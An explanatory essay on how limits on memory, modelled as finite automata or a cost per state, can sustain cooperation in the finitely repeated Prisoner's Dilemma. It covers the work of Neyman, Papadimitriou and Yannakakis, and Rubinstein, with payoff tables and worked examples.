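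Free information leads to a predictable loss only for an agent that applies Good's result without counting its reading time. Anyone who knew this could harm the agent by sending it long, accurate reports just before a deadline. An agent that ignores unrequested reports when time is short avoids this loss, but it will sometimes miss a report it should have read.

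## Cooperation in a repeated game with limited memory

A limit on memory can change the best way to play a game even if there is no penalty for using memory. The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Ideal players do badly in it, and players who can't keep count of the rounds can do much better.

### Reasoning back from the last round

In the version used here, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If nobody knows when the game will end, each player has a reason to cooperate, because the other can punish a defection in later rounds.

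Suppose both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so both will defect there whatever has happened before. Cooperating in round 9 therefore earns no reward in round 10, so both should defect in round 9 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction.

| Player A | Player B | A's total | B's total |
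|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates throughout | Cooperates throughout | 30 | 30 |
| Defects in round 10 | Cooperates throughout | 31 | 27 |
| Defects in round 10 | Defects in round 10 | 28 | 28 |
| Defects from round 9 | Defects in round 10 | 29 | 25 |
| Defects throughout | Defects throughout | 10 | 10 |

Whenever both players plan to start defecting in the same round, either can gain a point by starting one round earlier. Constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome, and it leaves them with 10 points each instead of 30. But people who play the game in experiments often cooperate for part of it, as Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues noted in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982).

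### Machines that cannot count the rounds

Abraham Neyman proposed an explanation in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players still maximize their payoffs and know how long the game is, but they have to play through finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed set of states. Each state specifies a move, and the next state depends only on the present state and the opponent's move.

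The "grim" machine has two states. It cooperates in the first until the opponent defects, then moves to the second and defects forever. Suppose two grim machines are to play n rounds, and one player looks for a better machine:

1. Defecting before the last round gains 1 point immediately, but loses 2 points in every later round, because the grim opponent now defects.
2. The only profitable plan is therefore to cooperate n − 1 times and defect in round n, which gains 1 point.
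3. Until then the opponent cooperates every time, so the new machine always receives the same input. If it ever returns to an earlier state, it goes around the same loop of states for the rest of the game.
4. To cooperate n − 1 times and then defect, it must pass through n different states.
5. A machine with fewer than n states can't do this, so the player keeps the grim machine.

Two grim machines are therefore in equilibrium under any limit from 2 to n − 1 states, and in the ten-round game each player gets 30. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same range for "tit for tat", a two-state machine that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

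Backward induction fails here at its first step, because neither player has a machine that can wait until round 10 to defect. Two machines that always defect are still in equilibrium, though, so the memory limit allows cooperation but does not guarantee it.

### Machines that are large enough to count

In a game of n rounds, a machine with n states can count the rounds, so two grim machines are no longer in equilibrium. Neyman's theorem still covers much larger machines. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman states that for any positive whole number k, if the game is long enough and both players' limits are between n^(1/k) and n^k states, some equilibrium gives an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff for full cooperation. If a million rounds is long enough for k = 10, the limits can be anywhere from 4 to 10^60 states.

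In this equilibrium, the players choose their machines at random and make each other use up memory. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls the opening moves "a password to heaven". The lecture slides describe a version by the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, in which the passwords are "business cards":

1. Each player plays a randomly chosen string of moves, its card, in the opening rounds.
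2. The players spend the same number of rounds evening out any difference in their scores.
3. They cooperate for a while.
4. Each plays a string that combines both cards, which proves that it still remembers them. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.
5. If either player departs from this pattern, the other defects for the rest of the game.

A machine needs a separate set of states for each card the opponent might play. To see why this stops a player from counting, suppose the cards are 10 moves long, so there are 1,024 of them, that each set takes 50 states, and that counting to the last round takes another 1,000. A machine with no spare states could count after one card only by giving up the sets for 20 others. It would gain about a point with probability 1/1,024, but with probability 20/1,024 it would fail the memory test and lose most of the benefit of cooperation.

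Papadimitriou and Yannakakis sharpened Neyman's theorem in 1994. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gives their conditions for a game of n rounds:

| Number of states | Result |
|---|---|
| Both players have at least 2^(n−1) | The only equilibrium is to defect in every round |
| At least one player has fewer than 2^(cn), where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)) | If n is large enough, some equilibrium gives each player an average of more than 3 − ε |

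With 2^(n−1) states, or 512 in the ten-round game, a machine can carry out any strategy. Over the rounds before the last, there are 2^(n−1) − 1 possible records of the opponent's moves, and the machine can have one state for each. In the last round it only has to make a move, so it can reuse an earlier state that makes that move, or add one if there is none. A limit of 2^(n−1) states therefore excludes no strategy, and backward induction works again.

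The other condition allows large machines only in long games. If ε is 0.1, c is about 0.0076. The bound is then about 6 × 10^22 states for 10,000 rounds but only about 190 for 1,000 rounds, far fewer than a machine needs to count the rounds.

Measuring memory in states also makes it look scarcer than it is for a computer. Counting to a million takes a million states but only 20 bits of memory, and a complete record of the opponent's moves over a million rounds fits in 125 kilobytes. In a game of that length, with ε at 0.1, the theorem guarantees cooperation only if one player has less than a kilobyte. Ordinary computers therefore have too much memory for these theorems to explain cooperation between them, unless something else restricts their programs. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017) similarly object in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* that automata are too narrow a model, since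 people can write computer programs. In an endless game, no finite automaton can follow the rule "defect if the other player has defected more often than cooperated", because the tally can grow without limit.

### When every state has a cost

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, charges for states instead of limiting them. The game goes on forever, so there is no last round from which to reason back, and ideal players can cooperate. Rubinstein's players care first about their average payoff, and prefer fewer states only when the payoffs are equal. Even this tiny cost prevents steady cooperation:

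1. Two grim machines cooperate in every round and never use their punishing states.
2. Either player can drop that state without losing any payoff, which leaves a machine that always cooperates.
3. The other player then gains by always defecting.

Rubinstein requires each machine to remain the best choice at every stage of the game, so players drop any state they will not use again. Only two kinds of outcome remain, in which either both players always defect or they take turns defecting alone. With equal turns, each player averages 2, and a player punishes the other for missing a turn by continuing to defect. This threat requires no extra state because the machine needs its defecting state anyway.

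Cooperation returns if the players choose their machines once and can't change them. In the 2021 survey, Rubinstein describes a machine that begins in a state called "Showoff". It defects until the opponent defects too, then switches to cooperating, and goes back to Showoff if the opponent defects again. Two such machines defect once and then cooperate forever. Neither player can drop Showoff, the punishing state, because both machines use it in the first round. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) studies equilibria of this less demanding kind.

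Two Showoff machines can sustain cooperation in a game with a known end if the penalty for extra states is large enough. Over 100 rounds, they earn 1 + 99 × 3 = 298 points each. A player could earn 299 by also defecting in round 100, but that takes 99 states instead of 2. If the penalty is more than 1/97 of a point per state, the player would lose more from the 97 extra states than the one point gained, so the two machines are in equilibrium. With a smaller penalty, counting the rounds raises the player's score, and the machines are no longer in equilibrium. Halpern and Pass also use a penalty for computation to explain why people cooperate in this game.

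These results depend on how the players value memory. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) proves that the full range of payoffs, including those from steady cooperation, is again achievable in the endless game if using more memory lowers a player's overall payoff and players can choose their automata at random.

### Loosening one player's limit

Cooperation doesn't require both players to be limited. In the ten-round game, suppose player A can use at most 8 states and player B can use 10. A uses the grim machine. B uses a machine that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in round 10, or earlier if A defects. B gets 31, the most anyone can get against a grim machine. A gets 27 and would do better by defecting in round 9, just before B does, but this would take 9 states. The best A can do with 8 is to defect from round 8, which also earns 27. Neither player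 can gain by changing machines, so they cooperate in nine rounds out of ten.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's condition also limits only one player. In the later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Neyman reaches a similar conclusion for a wide class of two-player games, provided that each machine's limit is at least the number of rounds. According to *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010), an automaton can also cooperate in almost every round with a perceptron, a simple model of a neuron, if the complexity of both is bounded.

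If the players can choose their own limits, each may want more memory than the other. Suppose each openly chooses between 8 and 512 states before the ten-round game, and they then play the cooperative equilibrium if there is one:

| | B has 8 states | B has 512 states |
|---|---|---|
| A has 8 states | 30 each | A gets 27, B gets 31 |
| A has 512 states | A gets 31, B gets 27 | 10 each |

This is a game of Chicken. Each player would like to be the only one with a large memory, but if both have one, they lose nearly everything they could have gained by cooperating.

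The memory limit also has to apply throughout the game. Rubinstein's 1986 model leaves out the effort of working out which machine is best, so the person who picks the machine can be an ideal reasoner who knows when the game ends. If that person could replace the machine during play, they could count the rounds themselves and, just before the last one, install a machine that defects. With two such people, backward induction would apply again.

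### Why the paradox disappears, and what the players must know

Neyman's result is an unusually clean case of a limit removing a paradox. The payoffs and the number of rounds stay the same, and the players still choose the best strategy available to them. The limit only removes strategies that backward induction needs. A single Prisoner's Dilemma is unaffected, because always defecting takes just one state. (Programs that read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round, but for a different reason.)

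In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson calls Neyman's solution ingenious but finds it equally interesting that computational limits do not remove other strange conclusions of classical economics. His example is Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which states that two ideal reasoners who start with the same probabilities must hold the same opinion if their opinions are common knowledge between them. Aaronson proved that a version of this holds even when the two can exchange only a limited amount of information.

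According to Aaronson, the players cooperate because both lack the memory to count the rounds, both know this, and both know that they both know it. The example with 8 and 10 states shows that a limit on one player can be enough, provided the other player takes it into account. If B thinks that A is another ideal player, B will reason by backward induction and defect from the start. A can then do no better than to defect as well, and each gets 10. Two players who can both count but each wrongly believe that the other is using a grim machine would cooperate until the last round and get 28 each.

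Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed that incomplete information about one or both players' options, motives or behavior can explain the cooperation seen in experiments. So even a player with plenty of memory may have reason to cooperate for much of the game if the opponent merely suspects that this player can't count the rounds.
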